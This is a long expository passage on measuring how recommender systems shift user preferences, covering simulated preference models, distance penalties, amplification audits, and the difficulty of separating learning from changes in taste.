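Once the network is trained, a program can use it to simulate users under a policy that nobody has deployed:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from her history.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the probabilities from the choice rule.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to her history, as if they had really happened, and returns to the first step.

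Averaging many such runs gives a distribution of preferences for each future step. The new policy will produce histories unlike the ones in the log, so the network has to generalise. Carroll and colleagues expect it to generalise better if the log comes from many different policies.

A forecast that starts today misses any change that the old policy has already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore add two networks to estimate how a user's preferences would have developed if she had met a different policy on her first day. One infers her initial preferences from her later choices. The other simulates her from that starting point under the alternative policy. This version doesn't recover the rest of her initial state of mind, such as what she expected the recommender to offer, and its estimates were somewhat less accurate.

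### The distance formula

To compare two paths of preferences, Carroll and colleagues look at the items the user chose under the new policy. They take her engagement with each item and subtract the engagement she would have had with the same item if she had held the baseline preferences. The distance is the expected total over all steps:

D = Σ E[x·u − x·b]

Here x is the item she chose at a given step, u is her preference vector at that step under the policy, and b is her baseline preference vector.

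In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user's preferences start at 130 degrees, a policy moves them to 270 degrees, and she picks an item at 270 degrees. Her engagement is 1, but with her initial preferences it would have been −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance.

Unlike an ordinary distance, D can be negative. Suppose the user's preferences drift from 130 to 80 degrees while the recommender keeps offering items at 130. Her engagement is now 0.64, but it would have been 1 under her initial preferences, so the step contributes −0.36 even though her preferences have moved 50 degrees. Positive and negative steps can cancel. D therefore measures how much a policy's engagement depends on the change in preferences, and it can miss a change that makes the user enjoy her choices less. Carroll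 and colleagues note that another formula could easily replace theirs.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this problem, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. He would rate that life highly under his old preferences and badly under his new ones, so D would be negative even though his preferences had reversed.

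The 2024 paper instead defines a policy as influencing someone if it changes the probabilities of the paths their preferences might take, compared with a system that does nothing. Derek's reversal counts as influence under this definition, but the definition gives only a yes or a no, and any difference counts, however small.

### Initial preferences and "natural" shifts

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call it "very crude", because people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to a recommender. A system that only minimised the distance from this baseline would act to keep the user's preferences as they were. The 2024 paper describes the resulting danger of lock-in, where a policy that keeps supplying conspiracy theories can look harmless if the user already liked them when the measurement started.

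Carroll and colleagues call the other baseline natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who could see and take in all the available content and control how her own preferences developed. No such user exists, so they substitute a user whose slates are random. Random slates at least prevent the policy from steering her preferences, including by giving her a false impression of what else is available.

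How good a substitute this is depends on the setting. In the simulation, the random recommender always shows every type of content in equal proportion, so the user sees some of everything. Eight random videos from a real catalogue would show a user much less of its range, and she might leave the site, which the simulated users can't do.

Random slates may also change preferences in ways few people would call natural. Under Curmei and colleagues' mere-exposure rule, random slates keep a user's preference vector near zero. If real people followed that rule, the baseline would describe a user with hardly any preferences, and a recommender that only let her keep her old favourites would appear to have changed her preferences.

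Studies of algorithmic amplification on social media have used other baselines. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), the most common is probably a feed that shows the newest posts first. Others are a different recommender or no platform. Comparing with no platform measures the platform's whole effect on a person, while comparing with another recommender measures only the effect of switching recommenders.

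Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far a system may let people's preferences diverge from a baseline policy. They also argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. If they are right, an operator has no neutral baseline to choose, and should report which one it chose along with the distance.

### Training with a penalty

An operator can use the distances to train a recommender as well as to judge one. The penalised objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Let E be engagement, I the engagement that the same choices would bring under the user's initial preferences, and N the engagement they would bring under her natural-shift preferences. With multiples v and w, the objective is

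E − v(E − I) − w(E − N) = (1 − v − w)E + vI + wN

Setting v and w to one third gives all three terms equal weight, as in the experiment. Penalising the distances then amounts to maximising E + I + N, which rewards the recommender for choices that would also have suited the user's other possible selves.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in the simulation described earlier, which they designed to reward recommenders for shifting preferences. Users' initial preferences clustered around 130 degrees.

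The researchers compared myopic policies, which consider only the next step, with long-horizon policies, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the total over many steps. To speed up training, they gave the recommenders estimates of users' preferences computed from the simulation's true rules, which a real operator would not have. The table shows cumulative scores averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

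| Policy | Engagement (E) | Under initial preferences (I) | Under natural-shift preferences (N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy got the most engagement by driving users away from their initial preferences and concentrating them in one region of the circle. The myopic policy pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Under the random recommender, users drifted towards a different region.

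With the penalty, the long-horizon policy's total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, while its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a loss of about 30%, which many operators would consider large, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. Because the policy was trained to maximise the total, the increase shows that the training worked but doesn't show that users were better off.

Subtracting I from E gives the distance from initial preferences. It is 7.57 for the long-horizon policy without a penalty and −0.93 with one. The negative figure means that users' preferences had moved, but the penalised policy led them to items that would have suited their initial preferences better than their current ones.

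The penalised myopic policy got more engagement than the unpenalised one, which is surprising because a penalty would normally reduce engagement. A policy that looks only one step ahead doesn't plan where users' preferences will end up, so the penalty may have accidentally shifted them in a direction that increased engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised policy's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

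Real systems may not fit neatly into either category. Many recommenders are myopic in form, since they pick whatever has the highest predicted value on a measure such as session length. But operators keep retraining them on the results of their own recommendations. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows that, under ideal conditions, this repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon training.

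### How accurate the learned model was

All the scores above use the simulation's true rules. An operator would have only a learned model, so Carroll and colleagues also trained one, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each and setting aside 2,500 of them for checking.

On those 2,500 histories, the model predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. It also reproduced the overall path of preferences under the random recommender. This was a fairly easy test because about 40% of the slates in the training data were the same even mix of content that the random recommender shows.

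In a harder test, Carroll and colleagues scored long-horizon policies with the learned model and compared the results with the true scores. They did this for policies trained on the true simulated users and for policies trained on the learned model. An operator would train on the learned model to avoid experimenting on people. The distances in the table follow from the published scores.

| Long-horizon policy | True total | Estimated total | True distance from natural shifts | Estimated distance |
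|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalty, trained on learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The learned model clearly separated the penalised policies from the others. It reversed the order of the two penalised policies, whose true totals are close, although Carroll and colleagues write that it kept the policies in the same order. It was much less reliable at estimating distance, giving only 41% and 61% of the true values for the unpenalised policies. An operator could have used it to reject the worst policies, but would have seriously underestimated how far they moved people.

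Carroll and colleagues also tested the model with a wrong choice rule, giving it incorrect values for how randomly users choose at different points on the circle. Its preference estimates remained close to those from exact calculation, though larger errors in the rule made them worse. A wrong rule also predicted choices less well on the histories set aside for checking, so a developer could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best.

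This error is mild because the rule still had the right form. The simulated users always knew what they liked, and the model was wrong only about how consistently they acted on it. The experiment did not include users who were still learning what they liked.

### Applying the method to real logs

No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a real platform's logs. In a 2024 discussion of how to learn people's changing preferences from data, Carroll and colleagues named their own 2022 paper as the closest existing procedure. The experiments in that paper were simulated, and the researchers could not guarantee that their results would carry over to real users.

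Other researchers have carried out parts of the procedure with real data. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes user models learned from YouTube Music logs, which the developers used to test policies in simulation. They aimed to identify new users' tastes more effectively, and did not measure changes in preference in the simulations.

Lankireddy and colleagues count the model in *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) among the few that, like Carroll and colleagues' model, learn from data how preferences change. It deals mainly with changes caused by outside factors, not by recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fits a choice model to Netflix data and accounts for how recommendations influence what people watch, but it does not try to establish whether past choices cause later ones.

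Studies that measure drift in real data often have no baseline. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares the categories of products that Amazon customers reviewed in successive periods, using a measure that is 0 when the mix of categories stays the same. The average was 0.795, and the typical user reviewed only new items in every period. The paper takes this as proof that preferences constantly evolve. But people who have just bought headphones rarely need another pair, and someone who buys a laptop in March and a coat in October may have had the same tastes all year. Without an estimate of what these customers would have bought under another recommender, the figures can't show what effect Amazon's recommender had.

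*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), by contrast, has a good baseline but does not measure preferences. The bots first watch the same sequence of videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them. Some then continue with the videos the person actually chose, while others follow the recommendations. The difference in how partisan these videos are is used to estimate the recommender's effect separately from the person's own intentions. Because bots have no tastes for the recommendations to change, the estimate covers only what people would watch, not what they would come to like.

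An operator with complete logs could better measure how far its recommender moves preferences, but it needs a record of the lists of recommendations shown to users as well as their clicks. The six months of news app logs in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) include these lists, but not everything users might have seen in the app. The logs also contain only the latest version of each user's stated preferences, so nobody can check inferred changes against what users said earlier.

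Missing slates matter because the recommender changes too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary intervention in a video feed had a lasting effect on the feed's contents, because the system updated its estimates in response to what users did. A model that includes the new slates can account for this, but one fitted only to clicks may attribute the change to the users.

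The most practical first test would be to predict the result of an experiment that a platform has already run. *UserArena* (2026) does this for eight shopping simulators, using a live comparison of two ranking policies. All eight correctly predicted which policy would have the higher click-through rate, but their estimates of the difference varied widely. The closest predicted 71% of the real difference, GPT-6-Sol 158%, GPT-6-Luna 215%, and the other five less than 30%.

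Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts behaviour well, that would justify some confidence in its estimates of preferences. This is reasonable if the model's choice rule is right, but clicks can't establish that it is. The researchers' 2024 paper lists a gap in the literature: work that tries to distinguish changes in what people want from changes in what they believe they want.

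## What a wrong user model does to a test for amplification

Confusing what people want with what they believe they want can reverse the verdict of an audit, as the first two documentary viewers show.

### Four verdicts on two viewers

Suppose each viewer watches nine documentaries that a recommender shows her, but a random recommender would have shown her only two in the same time. After two documentaries, the first viewer would expect 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53, and the second viewer's taste would also be 0.53, since the two match at every step.

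One auditor uses a single-preference model, which treats whatever drives a viewer's clicks as her preference. For both viewers, he finds that the preference has risen by 0.72 since the start and is 0.19 higher than it would have been with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues' distance metric would give the same figures for one more documentary at that point. A second auditor uses a model in which tastes are fixed and only beliefs change, so she finds no change in taste for either viewer.

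| | First viewer (learning) | Second viewer (drifting) |
|---|---|---|
| True change in taste since the start | 0 | 0.72 |
| True difference in taste from the random baseline | 0 | 0.19 |
| Single-preference auditor | 0.72 and 0.19: false alarm | 0.72 and 0.19: correct |
| Fixed-taste auditor | 0 and 0: correct | 0 and 0: missed case |

The fixed-taste auditor also interprets the 0.19 as a benefit. In her model, each viewer's true taste is 0.8, and a viewer's expectation is 0.27 below that after two documentaries but only 0.08 below it after nine. She therefore credits the recommender with helping both women find out what they like, although it created the second viewer's taste.

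The auditors also disagree about how much the viewers enjoyed the documentaries. The nine documentaries were worth 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 to the first viewer. The second viewer was indifferent to her first documentary and liked each later one a little more, for a total of about 4.9. The single-preference auditor would report 4.9 for both women, while the fixed-taste auditor would report 7.2 for both.

A false alarm can do harm if the operator acts on it. If the operator trains the recommender with a penalty for moving preferences away from the random baseline, the penalty would favor showing the first viewer fewer documentaries, which would leave her underrating something she likes.

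The same error can make a recommender look better than it is. Aridor and colleagues point out that useful recommendations may seem to broaden people's preferences when the recommendations have only encouraged exploration. An operator that says its service has widened users' tastes might be making the same mistake as the first auditor.

An auditor can get the right answer by accident for the third viewer, who learns and drifts at once. Nine documentaries raise her taste from 0.40 to 0.77, and two would have raised it to 0.51, so the true difference from the random baseline is 0.25. Her expectation would be 0.53 after nine and 0.29 after two, so the single-preference auditor also reports 0.25. But his figure includes 0.09 that comes from learning and leaves out 0.10 of drift that hasn't reached her expectation yet, and these errors nearly cancel. If he measures change from the start instead,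 they don't cancel, and he reports 0.53 when the true change is 0.37.

### The amplification paradox

Audits of real platforms have produced a similar disagreement. Several research teams had automated accounts follow YouTube's recommendations and found that the recommendations led to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. Others studied real browsing records and found that people mostly reached extreme videos from other websites or through subscriptions rather than through recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) describes a simulation in which both findings are true of the same recommender.

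There are 600 users and a catalogue of 600 items on five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. The more extreme a topic is, the more its appeal is concentrated among a few users. Each user has a fixed utility for every item. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar histories and suggests 20 items that they have consumed and she hasn't.

First, the recommender collects data from users who interact with it and choose items in proportion to their utility. Then the researchers test it on users whose histories they have replaced with a single item. In one test, these users pick at random from the recommendations, much as an automated account does. Whatever item they start with, the recommender shows them more and more Far Left and Far Right items. For users who start with one Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17%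 over 20 steps.

In the other test, users again choose in proportion to utility. Those who start in the Centre now rarely see or choose extreme items.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues test whether the recommender amplifies a topic by comparing a user's consumption with what she would choose from the whole catalogue without recommendations. If Left items account for 25% of her total utility but 50% of what she consumes, the recommender has amplified them. By this measure, it reduces the consumption of extreme topics on average, including among users who start with a Far Right item. Both tests use the same recommender and training data, so the opposite results come from differences in how the users choose.

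The researchers tried only one set of parameters and call the result something like an existence proof. It shows that the two kinds of study can be compatible, but not that this is what happens on YouTube. The mechanism depends on how few people a topic appeals to, not on whether it is political, so the researchers would expect the same effect for a niche topic like Japanese carpentry.

They conclude that audits need to model what users want. But an auditor still has to decide which utilities to use. Suppose a catalogue has as many documentaries as comedies, and each comedy has a utility of 1 for a certain viewer. Her early choices suggest that each documentary has a utility of 0.25, but she would give it 1 if she were fully informed. Documentaries make up 40% of what she watches.

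- With the utilities from her early choices, the benchmark is 0.25/1.25 = 20%, so the recommender has amplified documentaries.
- With her fully informed utilities, the benchmark is 1/2 = 50%, so it has reduced her consumption of them.

The second benchmark is right for someone who was still learning about documentaries. If the recommender had instead raised her taste for them from 0.25 to 1, this benchmark would hide the change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave changes in taste out of their model and suggest adding them in future work.

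Popularity raises the same difficulty. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) notes that someone may choose a popular item over a better one because she treats popularity as a clue to quality, or because she enjoys popularity itself, as when she likes watching what her friends are watching. Suppose film A has a quality of 0.6 and a popularity bonus of 0.5, and film B has 0.8 and 0.1. A viewer who adds the two numbers picks A whichever reason she has. An auditor who sees only her choices can't tell whether she lost 0.2 by picking A, because she cares only about quality, or gained 0.2, because she enjoys popularity as well.

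### When the best items stand for the whole category

A recommender can also harm a user by leaving her with a false belief, even if her taste doesn't change. Suppose the values of nature documentaries to a certain viewer follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A recommender that predicts her enjoyment well shows her only the best tenth, which are worth 1.755 on average. She starts out expecting 0 and doesn't realise that the films were selected. By the weighted average used for the first documentary viewer, after nine films she expects nature documentaries in general to be worth 0.9 × 1.755 = 1.58, although their average value to her is still 0.

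The mistake does her little harm while she keeps to the recommendations, because the recommended films are good. It harms her more when she chooses for herself, for example by subscribing to a nature channel. If a random comedy is worth 0.5 to her and she knows it, she loses 0.5 on average every time she picks a random nature documentary instead.

The single-preference auditor would detect the change but report it as a 1.58 rise in the viewer's taste, and trying to restore her old taste wouldn't correct her belief. A fixed-taste auditor who assumes that experience brings beliefs closer to the truth would count the whole rise as learning, so neither auditor would report that she now believes something false.

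People make this kind of mistake. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, but not all of those that disagreed. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it. A control group also saw approximate values for the missing numbers.

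In one task, the four visible numbers averaged 130, but someone who allowed for the two missing ones would have answered 110. The control group's average answer was 110, and the other group's was 119. Many participants either corrected fully or just averaged the numbers they could see. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce the error, but an on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut it by about half.

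Users can't know the exact rule that selects their film recommendations, which makes correcting for it harder than in this experiment. However, many of them presumably realise that a row labelled "top picks" isn't a random sample, which should make it easier. How much people overrate the categories they get recommendations from is therefore an open question. A platform could study it by asking users about films drawn at random.

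*Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2024) shows that when a user acts on an inflated belief, the disappointing experiences that follow may not lower it far enough. The consumer in the paper's model keeps one running average for everything sold under a platform's own brand. In one example, the brand offers a good product worth 4 to her half the time and a bad one worth 0 the other half. A competitor's product is always worth 3, and shopping elsewhere is worth 2.5. The consumer nearly always buys whatever she values most.

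If the platform promotes nothing, she values the brand below 2.5 and buys from the competitor. If the platform instead hides the competitor whenever the good product is on offer, she buys the good product and her opinion of the brand rises. So she also starts buying the brand when the competitor is visible. Some of those purchases turn out badly, and her opinion falls again. It settles at 3, even though the brand's products are worth only 2 on average. At that point she buys the bad product a third of the time it is on offer.

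Her average payoff is 3, the same as without promotion, so the competitor is the one who loses. But she could have averaged 3.5 by buying the brand only when the platform promoted it. The platform can do better by also hiding the competitor some of the time when the bad product is on offer. As it hides the competitor in closer to 60% of those cases, her average payoff falls towards 2.6. She includes every purchase correctly in her running average, but the platform influences which purchases she makes.

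### What a recommender gains from more engagement

When tastes can change, a recommender that maximises engagement benefits from moving users towards tastes it can easily satisfy. The second documentary viewer's click probability rose from 50% to 95% this way.

When tastes are fixed, informing users increases engagement only if they underrate the content. The first viewer's clicks also rose from 50% to 95%, and she was better off for it. But if a viewer with a taste of −0.8 also starts out expecting 0, her clicks would fall from 50% to about 5% after nine typical documentaries. Telling her the truth would help her but reduce the operator's clicks. An engagement maximiser therefore has a reason to correct people who are too pessimistic about its content and to leave the others alone. A provider may also deliberately slow learning, as in the model by Della Lena and colleagues.

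A platform can also gain by making useful information slow to arrive. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a user who visits a platform to decide between two actions. The right action is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, and at first each is equally likely to be right. Each unit of time she waits lowers her payoff by 2. She can absorb only so much information at once, so more reliable advice takes longer to arrive.

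| | Best for the user | Better for the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice is right | 73% | 92% |
| Average waiting time | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Value of the decision | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Cost of waiting | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Net benefit to the user | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The platform in the second column holds her attention 3.6 times as long and leaves her with almost none of the benefit. With the strategy that maximises engagement, her net benefit falls to zero, so she would have done just as well by guessing. Her beliefs are accurate throughout, and by the end she knows more than she would have chosen to learn given the time it took. An auditor who looked only for changes in taste or false beliefs would find nothing wrong.

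This result depends on a platform that knows the user's preferences perfectly and completely controls the information she gets. Hébert and Zhong show that limits on this control can leave her with some of the benefit. In some cases where her beliefs can only change gradually, she keeps all of it. The model also assumes that she values information only for the decision it helps her make, so it suits someone looking up which laptop to buy better than someone watching films for pleasure.

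False beliefs can be profitable too. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are for a while. A user who keeps consuming a glossy product eventually finds out that it is bad, but only after the gloss has worn off. Finding out takes 1/ρ + 1/γ on average, where ρ is the rate at which gloss wears off and γ is the rate at which bad news arrives after that. If bad news then takes a month to arrive, she finds out in about five weeks when the gloss lasts a week, and in 13 months when it lasts a year.

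The platform can tell from its data on similar users which products are glossy, and users don't realise that it can. When gloss fades quickly, this helps users, because the platform gains little from exploiting gloss and mostly steers them towards better products. When gloss lasts, the platform earns more by offering glossy products, and users are worse off than if it couldn't tell which products were glossy. The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that a larger catalogue can make the manipulation worse, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from.

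### A test that reports a range

A test for amplification should compare how much people would enjoy the content if they were fully informed, before and after a period with the recommender. It also needs a comparison group, because tastes change for other reasons. Let T₀ and T₁ be the average fully informed enjoyment of the favoured content before and after for people who use the recommender, and C₀ and C₁ the same for the comparison group:

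amplification = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

If the comparison group gets random recommendations, this gives (0.8 − 0.8) − (0.8 − 0.8) = 0 for people like the first documentary viewer and (0.72 − 0) − (0.53 − 0) = 0.19 for people like the second. The auditor should decide beforehand which content counts as favoured. Otherwise, they could look through hundreds of categories and report whichever rose most.

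A second figure would detect distorted beliefs. It is the difference between how much people expect to enjoy a randomly drawn item in a category and how much they enjoy such items on average. For the viewer who had seen only the best nature documentaries, the difference would be 1.58.

An auditor who has only logs can't calculate either figure directly, but he can work out what each plausible user model implies:

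1. Fit several models to the same record of slates and choices. They should include one with learning only, one with drift only, one with both, and one in which users learn but ignore how the recommender selected the items.
2. Set aside some of the data and drop any model that predicts the choices in it clearly worse than the others do.
3. Use each remaining model to simulate the recommender and the comparison policy, and calculate both figures.
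4. Report the lowest and highest values, along with the statistical uncertainty in each.

The two documentary viewers have the same clicks, so the auditor would report amplification of between 0 and 0.19 for them. Averaging the two figures would give about 0.09, which is wrong for both women. It would also imply that learning and drift were equally likely, and the clicks provide no evidence for that.

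The model with both processes belongs on the list because the true change in taste can lie outside the range between the two simple models' estimates. Suppose a viewer's taste rises steadily from 0.4 at her first documentary to 1.2 at her ninth. Her average enjoyment of the nine films is 0.8, so if she started out expecting 0 and gives that expectation the same weight as each film, she now expects 0.72. The drift-only model would estimate that her taste has changed by 0.72 since the start, and the learning-only model would estimate no change, but the actual change is at least 0.8.

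The auditor has good evidence of amplification if every plausible user model gives an estimate well above zero, and good evidence against it if every estimate is close to zero. Often the range will include both zero and values large enough to worry about. The auditor should then report that the data don't settle the question and specify what data would.

| Further data | What they would help to settle |
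|---|---|
| Enjoyment of randomly assigned films without predicted ratings, before and after, in two randomised groups | Whether the recommender changed people's tastes |
| Expected ratings and certainty before watching | Whether people were still learning |
| Expected and actual enjoyment of films drawn at random from a category | Whether people overrate the category |
| Complete records of slates | Whether choices changed only because the options did |

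The first kind of data would narrow the range most. The randomised study proposed earlier would collect it. Under the same assumptions as before, the study would need about 90 people per group to detect a difference of 0.19.

An operator could use the taste profiles that its system already keeps, but they may not track real changes in preference. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes written profiles for a large recommender and tests how stable they are. On a measure where 1 means identical, the profiles scored about 0.95 against new versions produced three and seven days later. But about 95% of their input hadn't changed in that time, so the result shows that the system describes the same record consistently. The paper leaves the profiles' response to real changes in preference for future work. A profile written from people's choices would also mix taste with belief.

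### If there is no stable taste to measure

This approach assumes that a viewer has a fully informed taste. Many psychologists and marketing researchers doubt that. They argue that people usually construct a preference when they face a question or choice, using the options, the wording and the situation. *Constructing Stable Preferences* contrasts this view with the standard assumption in economics that choices reveal underlying wants. If people do construct preferences this way, the first documentary viewer had no taste of 0.8 to discover, and the question of whether she learned or changed has no answer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed preferences exist.

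The anchoring experiments described earlier, such as those in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, give this objection some support. If a number on the screen can change how people rate a programme they have just watched, the answer they give without the number may be no closer to a true taste, and may just be what they say in a different situation.

One reply is that some of this evidence shows that preferences are hard to express, not that people have none. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson accepts that construction often matters but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects the difficulty of judging values in absolute terms. Someone may not know whether they would like a pillow labelled "medium" and still sleep badly on it. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that part of the bias from displayed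 predictions arises because the prediction and the answer use compatible scales. That part probably affects the ratings people give, not how much they enjoy the items. Learning can also produce shifts that look like construction even when tastes are fixed, as in the model by Della Lena and colleagues.

These arguments weaken the objection but don't remove it. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a response to Simonson, argues that construction can affect the experience itself as well as people's predictions of it, and that it is unclear what an inherent preference is. It also argues that constructed preferences can be stable. For example, a viewer who forms her opinion of documentaries anew every evening may reach the same opinion each time.

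The best reply is that the test only needs to measure enjoyment in a standard situation, not a taste that is independent of all circumstances. For example, people in both groups could watch a randomly assigned short film, with no predicted rating shown, and then say how enjoyable it was. They would do this before and after. If the situation affects everyone's answers in the same way, the effect cancels when the auditor compares the groups. If the recommender has changed how people construct their enjoyment in that situation, the results will show that change, which is worth knowing about. "Taste" then means how much a person enjoys something under stated conditions.

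An auditor can also check whether this kind of taste is stable enough to be useful. Suppose average enjoyment of documentaries varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, one person's enjoyment varies between documentaries with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone in the comparison group rates ten documentaries in each round. If their tastes hadn't changed, the correlation between the two rounds should be about 0.25/(0.25 + 0.10) = 0.71. A correlation near zero would mean that the ratings measure almost nothing lasting about any individual, although the group averages could still show an effect.

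The auditor could then repeat the test in a second situation, such as watching with friends. If the recommender raised enjoyment of documentaries in one situation and lowered it in the other, there would be no single answer to whether it had amplified a taste for them, and the auditor should report both results. Someone who rejects even this limited notion of taste can still measure changes in behaviour, an option that Carroll and colleagues mention. But the two documentary viewers behave identically, so such an audit would have to treat them alike.
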